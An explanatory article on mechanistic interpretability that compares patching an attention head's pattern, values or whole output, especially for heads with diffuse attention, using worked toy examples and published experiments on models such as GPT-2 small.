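# Patching attention patterns versus head outputs when attention is spread across many positions

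## What an attention head computes and what patching replaces

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. It moves information between positions in a text. At each position, the head gives a weight to every position it can read, then adds up the information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, has 1,024 heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their answers, want to know which heads a given behaviour depends on.

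Researchers mainly test whether an attention head matters by overwriting something inside it while the model runs and checking whether the answer changes. They can overwrite either the attention weights or the weighted sum that the head outputs. When a head spreads its attention over many positions, these two tests can lead to different conclusions about whether it matters.

### From tokens to a head's output

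A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each later layer as adding to these vectors. The running total at each position, called the residual stream, is the token's initial vector plus what earlier layers have added there. Attention layers move information between positions, and the feed-forward layers between them work on one position at a time. At the end, the model converts the last position's total into logits, one score for each possible next token.

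Take a single head at a single position, and number the positions it can read from 1 to n. These are its source positions. In a model that writes from left to right they are the position itself and everything before it. The head multiplies the residual stream at its own position by a learned matrix to get a query q. From the residual stream at each source it computes a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, with two further learned matrices. Then:

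sᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

z = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The first line scores how well each key matches the query, where d is the length of the key vectors. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) explains the division by √d as a guard against vanishing gradients in the softmax. The softmax turns the scores into nonnegative weights that sum to one, and these weights are the head's attention pattern. Since every source position shares the same denominator, no weight can rise without others falling. The third line computes z, the weighted sum of the values. The head then multiplies z by another fixed matrix, the output projection, to produce the head output, which it adds to the residual stream at its own position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add.

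Queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, and values and the output projection determine what information it moves from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two parts are fully separable, which is why an experimenter can replace one and keep the other. But the keys and values at a source position both come from the same residual stream, so changing a word in the prompt will usually change both the attention pattern and the values.

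### Activation patching and ablation

An activation is any intermediate quantity that a network computes, such as a query, a pattern or a head output. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing the chosen component's activation with the saved one. Everything downstream uses the replaced value. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", the component carried information about which landmark the prompt named. The experimenter then repeats this for other components, often across the whole model.

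Patching a single head is a very local edit. In a typical case, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) overwrites z for one head at one position, just before the output projection, and lets all other heads, positions and feed-forward layers run as usual. Overwriting the head's output just after the projection would have the same effect, because the projection is a fixed matrix.

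Ablation, the older technique, removes a component and does not need a second prompt. The simplest form sets the activation to zero. Other forms substitute an average or a value from another input, and the choice can change the conclusion. Ablation is not selective. On the Colosseum prompt, the model's activations reflect that the text is English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component removes whatever information it held about all three. Patching in an activation from the Louvre prompt changes only what differs between the prompts, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend patching.

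Researchers intervene on attention heads because an attention pattern shows where a head reads, but not whether anything later in the model uses what the head brings back. For some years, researchers mostly just inspected the patterns. Kadem and Zheng describe how findings in 2019 undermined that practice. Jain and Wallace found that very different patterns could yield identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing the most heavily weighted tokens often changed little, and that removing lightly weighted ones sometimes changed a great deal.

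### Necessary and sufficient components

Patching can run in two directions between a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version of the clean one. Noising, as Heimersheim and Nanda call it, copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

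Necessity does not imply sufficiency, or the reverse. Suppose two components A and B feed a third, which produces the right answer only if both are intact (a logical AND). Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not bring the right answer back, because B is still corrupted, so A is not sufficient. If the third component instead needs only one of A and B to be intact (a logical OR), restoring A alone brings the answer back, so A is sufficient. Corrupting A alone does no harm, because B is still intact, so A is not necessary.

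The OR case is more misleading for anyone counting important heads. Two heads that do the same job will each look unnecessary when removed one at a time, even though the model fails without both. In what follows, a head is "necessary" if removing it, under a stated replacement, lowers performance on a stated task. A head that isn't necessary in this sense may still contribute to the task.

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, report an unusually clean instance, though for a whole attention layer of four heads rather than a single head. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of five symbols. Each prompt shows four strings with their answers, and the answer is either always the first symbol (copy-first) or always the last (copy-last). The model must infer the rule and apply it to a fifth string. In models that saw mostly copy-last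 early in training, the team replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average over the dataset. Accuracy on copy-first fell to about 2%, but accuracy on copy-last stayed at 99.1%, so by this test copy-last does not depend on the layer.

They then ran the reverse test, corrupting the copy-last prompts by changing the example answers to follow the first-symbol rule. This cut accuracy on the original answer to 2.8%. Restoring only the keys and values of that same layer from the clean run brought accuracy back to 98.4%, the clean level. The layer is therefore sufficient for the task but not necessary. Bruijns and colleagues explain that the first attention layer already writes the copy-last answer into the residual stream, where the second feed-forward layer reads it. The second attention layer can also solve the task, so the two routes act as an OR in which either is enough.

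Restoring a late component's activation also restores the contributions of earlier components to it, so the late component can be sufficient to recover the answer even when the earlier ones are necessary. In a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words to predict "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone recovers the answer, but the head is still necessary, since noising the head breaks the prediction.

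### Diffuse attention and how to measure it

A pattern is diffuse when it spreads its weight over many source positions and no single one holds a large share. Two numbers put this on a scale. The first is entropy,

H = −(a₁ ln a₁ + … + aₙ ln aₙ),

measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one source has all the weight and reaches ln n, its maximum, when the weights are equal. The second is the effective number of sources,

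N = 1 / (a₁² + … + aₙ²).

A head that divides its weight equally among 100 positions has N = 100, and one that puts all its weight on a single position has N = 1. The sum of squares in the denominator is the probability that two positions drawn independently according to the weights are the same.

The same quantity has several names. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) uses the physics term "inverse participation ratio" for the sum of squares averaged over positions. This ratio shrinks like 1/n for diffuse attention and stays of order one when a few positions dominate. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses the Rényi entropy of order 2, which is the logarithm of N.

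Entropy also converts into a count, since exp(H) is the number of equally weighted sources that would have the same entropy. The two counts agree for a uniform pattern but can differ widely for others, because N squares the weights and so emphasises the largest. The difference matters in practice because of attention sinks, which are tokens, such as the start-of-text marker, that receive weight when a head has nothing relevant to retrieve. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured every head of Mistral-7B on passages from novels and found about 60% of all attention weight on sinks, under a broad definition that includes newlines and the first 64 positions. If a head puts 0.6 of its weight on one sink and spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over 100 other tokens, its N is 2.8 and its exp(H) is 12.4. If the sink is excluded and the other weights are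 rescaled, both are 100. Anyone who calls a head diffuse or focused should state which measure they used and how they treated sinks.

Here, "diffuse" always means that attention is spread over many positions. Oskin labels 1,005 of the 1,024 heads "diffuse" in a different sense, meaning that a head mixes operations, such as reading the previous token or reading distant content words, and no one operation accounts for most of its weight.

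Prompt length also complicates comparisons, because a longer prompt allows a higher entropy. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides H by ln n, which gives a number between 0 and 1, and counts a head as high-entropy if this number stays above 0.5 on all eleven of the paper's tasks. A normalised entropy of 0.5 corresponds to an even spread over √n sources, which is about 9 sources on the paper's short arithmetic prompts and about 55 on its retrieval prompts of some 3,000 tokens.

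Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found broad heads early in the study of transformers. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, they extracted the attention patterns of all 144 heads of BERT, a model that reads whole passages in both directions, on 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens each. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, had very high entropy and typically gave no single word more than 10% of their weight, which makes N at least 10. Clark and colleagues described the output of such a head as roughly a "bag-of-vectors" representation of the sentence. When the weights are nearly equal, z is close to the plain average of the values, so it doesn't show which position supplied what. In the last layer, attention from the special token that BERT uses to judge a whole passage had an average entropy of 3.89 nats, as broad as an even spread over 49 tokens.

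They did not test the effect of removing these heads. Later interventions suggest that breadth by itself is a poor guide to a head's importance. Chen and colleagues disabled four broad, high-entropy heads in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 32 to 7. Disabling three low-entropy heads lowered it only to 29, and disabling four randomly chosen heads at a time left it between 27 and 37. Depth could explain much of the gap, because all four high-entropy heads were in the first two layers, three of them in the first, and no random set included more than one head from the first layer. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2025 pruning method that removed high-entropy heads with stable results, though only on sentiment classification.

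A broad attention pattern can be a sign that a head computes nothing. In the model studied in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026), pruning whole heads to 70% sparsity by zeroing their weights raised average attention entropy from 2.0 to about 3.5 nats. Entropy rose because a head with zeroed weights gives every source the same score, so the softmax returns a nearly uniform pattern.

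Concentrated attention is not a reliable sign that a head is important, either. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compares heads in a transformer built for tabular data. On a multiplication task, two heads in the first layer had equally concentrated attention, each with an entropy of 0.22, but only one had a large effect when ablated.

### Four example heads

Real heads mix several of these complications, so the worked examples in later sections use four invented heads in which every quantity is known. Each has 100 source positions and no sink. A value is normally a vector, but a single number can represent the part that matters for the task, which is the value's component, after the output projection, along the residual stream direction that favours the right answer. The right answer is always the answer to the clean prompt. A positive number means the value pushes towards that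 answer, and a negative number means it pushes away.

The **selector** is a focused head, included for contrast. In both prompts, one source has the value +1, another has −1, and the other 98 have 0. The head puts all its weight on the +1 source in the clean prompt and on the −1 source in the corrupted prompt.

The **constant head** gives each source a weight of 0.01, and every value is +2 whichever prompt it reads. It always writes 2.

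The **content-averaging head** also uses equal weights of 0.01, but its values depend on the text. On the clean prompt, 75 of them are +1 and 25 are −1, so the output is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. On the corrupted prompt, the counts are reversed and the output is −0.5.

The **reweighting head** has values of +1 on the 50 sources of half A and −1 on the 50 sources of half B in both prompts. Only the weights change, each by a small amount. On the clean prompt, each source in A gets a weight of 0.015 and each in B gets 0.005, so A gets three quarters of the total weight and the output is again 0.5. On the corrupted prompt, the two halves swap weights and the output is −0.5.

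| Head | Clean output | Corrupted output | What differs between the prompts | Effective number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | +1 | −1 | the weights | 1 |
| Constant | +2 | +2 | nothing | 100 |
| Content-averaging | +0.5 | −0.5 | the values | 100 |
| Reweighting | +0.5 | −0.5 | the weights | 80 |

The reweighting head's squared attention weights sum to 50 × 0.015² + 50 × 0.005² = 0.0125, so its effective number of sources is 1/0.0125 = 80. Its normalised entropy is 0.97, and no source ever holds more than 1.5% of the weight. The difference between the two weights would be easy to miss on a heat map, although it alone determines the sign of the output. The content-averaging head produces the same two outputs with a fixed attention pattern.

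## Choosing the prompts and the measure of effect

Activation patching can reveal a head only if its activations differ between the two prompts. The constant head writes +2 on both of its prompts, so copying its pattern, values or output from one run to the other changes nothing, even if the right answer depends on that +2.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, holds that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". It corrupts prompts in two ways, by swapping either the symbol or the content of the correct option. Its view of the corrupted prompt comes from Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), who tested published circuits, sets of components that supposedly produce a behaviour together, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. A circuit's score depended heavily on details of the intervention. They compared seven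 earlier studies on six such details, including the positions patched and the direction of the patch, and no two studies had made the same choices.

### Which token to change

The clearest demonstration uses the indirect object identification task, in which the model reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should answer "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already mapped the heads that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, uses for this task. Three name movers attend to a name and copy it into the prediction, and four S-inhibition heads largely control the name movers. Two negative name movers make the right answer less likely.

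Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched each head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run, averaging over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one name mover. When they instead replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names and kept the second "John", they detected all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads. The two experiments used the same model and task but produced very different lists of important heads.

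### One changed token in a diffuse head

Researchers usually prefer minimal pairs, prompts that differ in as little as one token, because any effect then has a clear cause. For a head that spreads its attention across many positions, such a pair can make the effect too small to see.

Suppose that one source changes and that the query and all other keys and values stay the same. Let the source's weight and value be a and v on the first prompt and a′ and v′ on the second, and let m be the weighted average of the other values. The softmax rescales all the other weights by the same factor, so m does not change. The head's weighted sum is av + (1 − a)m on the first prompt, and the difference between the prompts is

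z′ − z = a′(v′ − m) − a(v − m).

If both weights are small, the difference is small. In the content-averaging head, every weight is 0.01, so flipping one value from +1 to −1 moves the output by 0.02. Flipping all 50 values that differ between its two prompts moves it by 1. A sweep that uses a one-token pair and keeps only the heads with unusually large effects would probably discard this head, even if flipping all 50 values showed it to be essential.

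The changed token can still have a large effect if it receives a large weight on the second prompt, since a′ is then no longer small. The effect can also be large if the token is at the head's own position, where it changes the query and therefore the score of every source. One new token there could move the reweighting head from +0.5 to −0.5.

Hahn proved a general version of the limit in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019). Changing one input symbol, other than the last, moves a transformer's final activation by at most a constant divided by the input length n. The proof assumes bounded attention scores, which prevent any source from keeping a fixed share of the weight as n grows. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) avoids the limit by multiplying the scores by ln n. If one source among 100 has a score of 1 and the rest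 have 0, this raises its weight from about 0.03 to 0.50. The loss of sensitivity therefore comes from diffuse attention, not from attention in general. In *Transformers need glasses!* (2024), Barbero, Banino and colleagues proved a related result for decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right. Some different inputs give almost identical representations at the last token, which leads to errors in counting and copying.

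In later layers, one changed token can reach a diffuse head through many positions. Attention can spread information from the first layer on, though *All for One* (2025), a study of mental arithmetic, notes that early layers may spread little and work mostly on individual tokens. Tokens near the start can influence the most positions. *Stem* (2026) points out that the first token's value enters the attention output at every position, and the next layer reads from those outputs. If earlier heads carry the change to 50 of the content-averaging head's sources and flip their values, a prompt pair that differs in one token changes the head's output by the full 1.

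In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) traced a case of such spreading in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had read "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambia-related features at the position of "a". Replacing "chikumbuso" would probably also change what later heads read at "a".

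Hahn's proof allows for this spreading, but its constant grows exponentially with depth. For a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, one factor in the constant is 12¹², or about 9 trillion, so the bound isn't useful for prompts of ordinary length. Saving the head's values on both prompts and counting how many differ is more useful. The experimenter can also change 1, 5, 25 and then 50 relevant tokens. If the content-averaging head is in the first layer, its output will move by 0.02 for each token changed. Larger changes are less precise than a minimal pair because they may alter several properties of the text at once. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes when searching for components and a wide range of prompts when confirming a proposed circuit.

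### Aligning the positions

A pattern patch needs more closely matched prompts than an output patch. The output at one position is a single vector of fixed size, so an experimenter can copy it between prompts of different lengths as long as the two positions play the same role. A pattern has one weight for each source position. If the copied pattern has 100 weights and the run being patched has 104 values, they can't be paired one to one. The prompts must therefore have the same number of tokens up to the patched position, and each weight must fall on a token with the same role as in the original prompt.

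Prompts of equal length can still be misaligned. Suppose sources from the reweighting head's two halves, A and B, alternate through the text. Shifting the head's clean weights by one token gives A's weights to B and B's to A, so the output moves from +0.5 to −0.5. The genuine corrupted pattern would have the same effect, so the experimenter could mistake an alignment error for a finding. If A and B are instead two solid blocks, the same shift moves the output by only about 0.02.

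The simplest remedy is to write or select prompts that match. Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts, with the same number of tokens in both prompts of each pair. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes full alignment, in which every prompt follows one template, from partial alignment, in which the wording varies and only certain roles match. For example, indirect object prompts from different templates share the two names, the repeated name and the final token. Partial alignment is enough for patching outputs at those positions, but it does not determine where to put the remaining weights of an attention pattern.

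Haklay and colleagues handle prompts of unequal length with a schema that divides each prompt into labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be labelled as the subject, although they differ in length. The method adds up importance scores within each span. Moving an attention pattern between such prompts would also require a rule for dividing a span's weight among its tokens, and for a diffuse head that rule could determine much of the result.

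Ignoring positions altogether has drawbacks too. Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 small by estimated importance on the indirect object task, once letting positive and negative scores at different positions cancel and once not. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between different samples of the data. Pooling scores across positions can also rank a connection with small effects at many positions above one with a large effect at a single position.

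Another option is to patch only where the texts match. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses prompts of different lengths but keeps the model's response fixed, and identifies each patch by its position in the response. This works for activations at single positions, but an attention pattern in the response still covers the preceding prompt, whose length differs between the two texts.

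A pattern patch can avoid the problem by taking both patterns from the same text. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) copied earlier attention outputs from a persuasive prompt into a run on an anonymised one. It then recorded the patterns that later heads produced at the final token and tested whether those patterns alone reproduced the effect. Because the recorded patterns come from the anonymised prompt, they fit its source positions exactly.

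In some tasks, positions have no fixed roles to align across inputs. *InversionView* (2024) gives the example of counting how often a character occurs, where the relevant positions change with every input. A single circuit for all inputs must connect every position, which explains little, while a separate circuit for each input is laborious to find and hard to summarise. Diffuse heads are well suited to counting, so this problem is likely to be common with them.

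### Noise or replaced tokens

Adding random noise to the input also keeps the positions aligned, because it does not change the prompt's length. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing tokens by similar ones. They added noise only to the key tokens, and the noise had three times the spread of the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input.

The two methods often located the computation in different places. On the 145 factual pairs, restoring feed-forward layers of the larger GPT-2 XL in groups of five produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise and a much weaker one with replacement. Across group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, replacement instead gave the sharper result. When the task was to choose a year later than one in the prompt, the two methods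 picked out mostly different heads.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise puts the model into states that never occur with ordinary text, and they found some evidence in the name mover heads. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After replacement, they showed the same pattern with the two names' roles exchanged. After noise, they largely lost their preference, giving 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values then recovered the full logit difference under replacement but only about half of it under noise.

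Noise has a serious drawback for pattern patching. Attention weights from a noised run line up exactly with the source positions, but the noise itself may have spread them out. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens where possible and using noise only when no suitable tokens align. They do not conclude that results from noise are generally false. Their 2023 experiments covered models of up to six billion parameters and only patched clean activations into corrupted runs.

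### Measuring the effect

The measure can hide a head as easily as the prompts can. The logit difference L is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Zhang and Nanda scaled the effect of a patch as

(L patched − L corrupted) / (L clean − L corrupted),

so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. They compared this with the change in the right answer's probability. With replaced tokens, the logit difference detected both negative name movers, but probability missed one of them. The right answer's average probability in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The detection threshold was a fall of 0.027, and the missed head caused a fall of 0.022. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the starting probability dropped to 0.0005. Probability then detected neither negative head, while the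 logit difference still found both.

Small effects raise a similar problem. Contributions to the residual stream add up roughly linearly in the logits, but the same change in a logit can produce very different changes in probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Suppose the model is choosing between two answers, and each unit of the content-averaging head's output adds one unit of logit difference. Flipping one of the head's values then changes the probability by half a percentage point if the answers are tied, but by only 0.02 of a point if one answer already has 99% probability. Accuracy doesn't change unless the patch changes which answer is more likely.

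The logit difference can also be misleading. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers' logits separately. KL divergence, another measure, compares the model's whole output distribution with the original one, so it registers any change, including changes unrelated to the task.

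In 2026, *Ghost Heads Across Training* showed that the choice of measure can change whether a particular head appears important. The study followed the open model OLMo-3-7B through pretraining, mid-training and a final stage of reinforcement learning. It scored patches both by whether they restored the model's most likely answer (greedy patching) and by how they changed the output distribution. The measures agreed on most components but disagreed on a set of "ghost heads", which did well at restoring the top answer while having almost no effect on the distribution.

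A near tie can produce this result. If the right answer's logit is 0.01 below the top one, a patch that adds 0.02 makes it the top answer but raises its probability by only about half a percentage point. Flipping a single value in the content-averaging head would be enough to do this, and the head would look decisive by the greedy measure.

Ghost heads were most prominent when the training objective changed, and they faded within each phase. During mid-training, patching effects concentrated in a few heads that both measures agreed on, and reinforcement learning did not bring the ghost heads back. The pattern also appeared in three model families. A head's apparent importance can therefore depend on the checkpoint tested as well as on the measure.

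### Patching direction

Noising one component at a time misses the members of an OR arrangement, and denoising misses the members of an AND, as in the earlier examples. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third arrangement, the adder, in which each component contributes its own share.

| Arrangement of A and B | Noising one at a time | Denoising one at a time |
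|---|---|---|
| AND | finds both | finds neither |
| OR | finds neither | finds both |
| Adder | finds both | finds both |

They used these differences to sort the connections in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, then removed one or two connections leading into the same component. In AND arrangements, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. In OR arrangements, removing one did little damage. In adders, removing two did much more damage than removing one. Connections in an OR almost always had the same function, while those in an AND usually had different functions.

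Many automated searches remove components one at a time and restore a component only if removing it does harm. In an OR arrangement, such a search discards whichever member it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the resulting circuit depends on the order of testing. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that combining noising and denoising gave more consistent circuits, though these reproduced the model's output no better than circuits found by noising alone.

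With fixed attention weights, a diffuse head's output is a sum over sources, but downstream components can make the head look like part of an AND or an OR. Suppose three content-averaging heads feed a component that switches on when their total exceeds 1. Each head contributes 0.5 on the clean prompt and −0.5 on the corrupted one, so the totals are 1.5 and −1.5. Noising one head lowers the total to 0.5 and switches the component off, while denoising one head raises it only to −0.5 and leaves the component off, so the heads behave like an AND. If the threshold is −1 instead, the component stays on when one head is noised and switches on when one is denoised, so the heads behave like an OR. The heads are identical in both cases, yet noising would show that each is necessary in the first case and none is in the second. Other heads may also compensate for a patched head, which makes noising understate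 its role further.

### Narrow tasks and broad text

A patching experiment shows only what a head does on the chosen task, even when the prompts, measure and direction are chosen carefully. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, an interactive tool, to examine heads across a broad range of text, and found that the heads' behaviour rarely matched what a narrow task had suggested. Earlier work had found that one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 helps track the width of a line of text. The same head also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and joins the pieces of long words. A patching experiment on line breaks would reveal only the first of these roles.

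Another head had appeared to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question. More generally, it seems to pick out relevant content that the model is about to repeat. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single behaviour, though they examined only a handful of examples closely and are not fully convinced.

They also studied only one link at a time, between a reading position and a single source. They note that this would miss any behaviour that depends on competition among sources. The reweighting head is an example, because its output depends on how its two halves share the weight.

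## Replacing the pattern, the values or the whole output

Patching the output doesn't distinguish the content-averaging head from the reweighting head, because it replaces the weighted sum of the values, and both heads produce the same two outputs. Patching the attention weights and the values separately shows which of them changed the output.

### Four combinations and three terms

Let source i have weight aᵢ and value vᵢ in the clean run, and weight aᵢ′ and value vᵢ′ in the corrupted run. Two sets of weights and two sets of values make four possible sums. With Σ for adding up over all source positions, they are:

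| | Clean values | Corrupted values |
|---|---|---|
| Clean weights | Σaᵢvᵢ (no patch) | Σaᵢvᵢ′ (value patch) |
| Corrupted weights | Σaᵢ′vᵢ (pattern patch) | Σaᵢ′vᵢ′ (output patch) |

The labels describe patches into the clean run. If z is the clean sum and z′ the corrupted one, then

z′ − z = Σ(aᵢ′ − aᵢ)vᵢ + Σaᵢ(vᵢ′ − vᵢ) + Σ(aᵢ′ − aᵢ)(vᵢ′ − vᵢ).

From left to right, these are the pattern term, the value term and the interaction term. A pattern patch changes the sum by the pattern term alone, and a value patch by the value term alone. The interaction term multiplies the change in each weight by the change in the value it applies to, so it appears only when the experimenter replaces both. An output patch changes the sum by all three terms.

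The split is exact both before and after the output projection, because the projection is linear. Effects on the logits may not add up exactly, since later layers can respond nonlinearly to the head's output.

The attention weights sum to one in both runs, so the changes in weight sum to zero. If the values are equal at every position, a pattern patch therefore leaves the head's output unchanged, however much the weights change. If the values all change by the same amount between runs, the interaction term is zero for the same reason.

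The three patches enter the forward pass at different points:

- A pattern patch overwrites the weights just after the softmax, before the head multiplies them by the values. It tests whether it matters where the head reads, given what the current run holds at each position.
- A value patch overwrites the values just before that multiplication. It tests whether it matters what the head finds at its sources, given where it reads. In some models several heads share one set of values (four heads in Mistral-7B), so the patch has to change only the copy that the chosen head uses.
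- An output patch overwrites the finished sum. It tests whether the difference in what the head writes matters, whatever caused it.

A pattern patch should replace the whole pattern, not just one weight. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that patching single weights breaks the rule that they sum to one, which could matter if the model relies on the head for a steady bias. The constant head outputs 2 under any pattern whose weights sum to one, but raising one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 and leaving the rest alone would lift its output to 2.02.

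### The four example heads

Here is how far each example head's output falls in the clean run when the experimenter patches in activations from the corrupted run:

| Head | Output patch | Pattern patch | Value patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Content-averaging | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reweighting | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No head here changes both its attention weights and its values, so the interaction term is zero and the pattern and value patches add up to the output patch.

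A head that spreads its attention across many positions can still affect the result even when patching its attention pattern has no effect. The content-averaging head has the same even weights in both runs, so swapping them changes nothing, but its output differs by a full unit. Someone who screened heads only by patching their patterns would wrongly discard this one.

Trained models can contain heads like this. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small transformers trained to predict the next step of a random walk on a grid, where each walk must reach a set endpoint after 20 steps. The models received up to eight steps. A walker's position is the sum of its steps, so the average step is the position divided by the number of steps. The trained attention head had a nearly uniform pattern, and the residual stream just after it encoded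 this average. If one walk has six steps right and two left, and another has two right and six left, their average horizontal steps are +0.5 and −0.5, the same values that the content-averaging head outputs. Swapping the attention patterns between the two walks would barely change either average, but swapping the values would exchange the averages.

Value patches can mislead in the same way. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text. Each image was a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and the model had to name the letter in a given shape. At the word for the shape, 16 "binding heads" selected the panel to read. When the team replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run that pointed to another panel, the model named that panel's letter 85.9% of the time. When they instead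 gave these heads the image values from the other run, 95.4% of answers stayed the same. The values carry each panel's location, which the model needs, but the locations were identical in the two images.

A different set of 16 heads, the "relay heads", passed the chosen location on to the position where the model answers. Patching only the values in these heads moved 87.5% of answers to the other panel. So even within one model and task, some heads carry the signal in their attention patterns and others in their values.

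The reweighting head shows how a diffuse pattern can carry a signal through many small, coordinated changes. Each of its weights moves by only 0.01, but 50 sources lose weight and 50 gain it, so half of the total weight moves from half A to half B. A useful measure of this is the share of weight moved,

½(|a₁′ − a₁| + … + |aₙ′ − aₙ|).

A pattern patch can't change the output by more than this share times the gap between the largest and smallest values. For the reweighting head, the limit is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the patch reaches it because every source that loses weight has the value +1 and every source that gains weight has −1. If the same gains and losses were assigned to sources at random, they would mostly cancel, and the output would typically move by about 0.1. The largest change in any one weight is 0.01 in both cases, so it is a poor predictor of a pattern patch's effect.

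### Separate patches in GPT-2 small

All three patches have been standard tools for some time. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the widely used TransformerLens library, applies them to the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. It uses eight prompts, in pairs that differ only in which name is repeated, and patches activations from the clean run into the corrupted one.

Output patches identified heads at three depths. Early heads detect that a name is repeated, middle heads (including the S-inhibition heads) carry that information to the end of the sentence, and late name movers use it there. Value patches identified only the middle heads, while pattern patches identified only the early and late ones. For each head, the effects of the value and pattern patches added up to roughly the effect of the output patch, so the interaction between them was small.

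The prompts help explain this result, because for most of the heads that matter they change either the attention pattern or the values, but not both. The two runs are identical up to the repeated name, so the values at the two names in the first clause are the same in both. The late heads attend to one of those two names, and only the name they attend to changes. The middle heads attend to the repeated name in both runs, and only the information stored there changes.

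Nanda notes that the heads in this task also mostly act between one source and one destination. A head with diffuse attention could easily read from both sides of a changed token. Sources before the token would keep exactly the same values, but sources after it could change in both weight and value, so they could contribute to an interaction between the two.

### When neither partial patch has an effect

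Suppose a fifth head gives each of its 100 sources a weight of 0.01 in the clean run, where every value is +0.5. In the corrupted run, half A gets three quarters of the weight and half B gets one quarter, and the values become −1.5 in A and +2.5 in B.

The clean output is 0.5. Patching only the pattern leaves it at 0.5 because the clean values are all equal. Patching only the values also leaves it at 0.5, because −1.5 and +2.5 average to 0.5 under even weights. Patching the whole output gives 0.75 × (−1.5) + 0.25 × 2.5 = −0.5, a fall of 1 that comes entirely from the interaction term. An experimenter who tried only the pattern and value patches would conclude that the head's output doesn't differ between the prompts.

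The result also depends on the direction of the patch. The corrupted run has an output of −0.5, and restoring either the clean pattern or the clean values alone brings it back to 0.5, so the pattern and the values form an OR. In general, restoring the clean pattern in a corrupted run reverses both the pattern term and the interaction term. The difference between the effects of the two pattern patches, one in each direction, is therefore the size of the interaction. Here that size is 1, because corrupting the pattern in the clean run has no effect, while restoring it in the corrupted run has an effect of 1.

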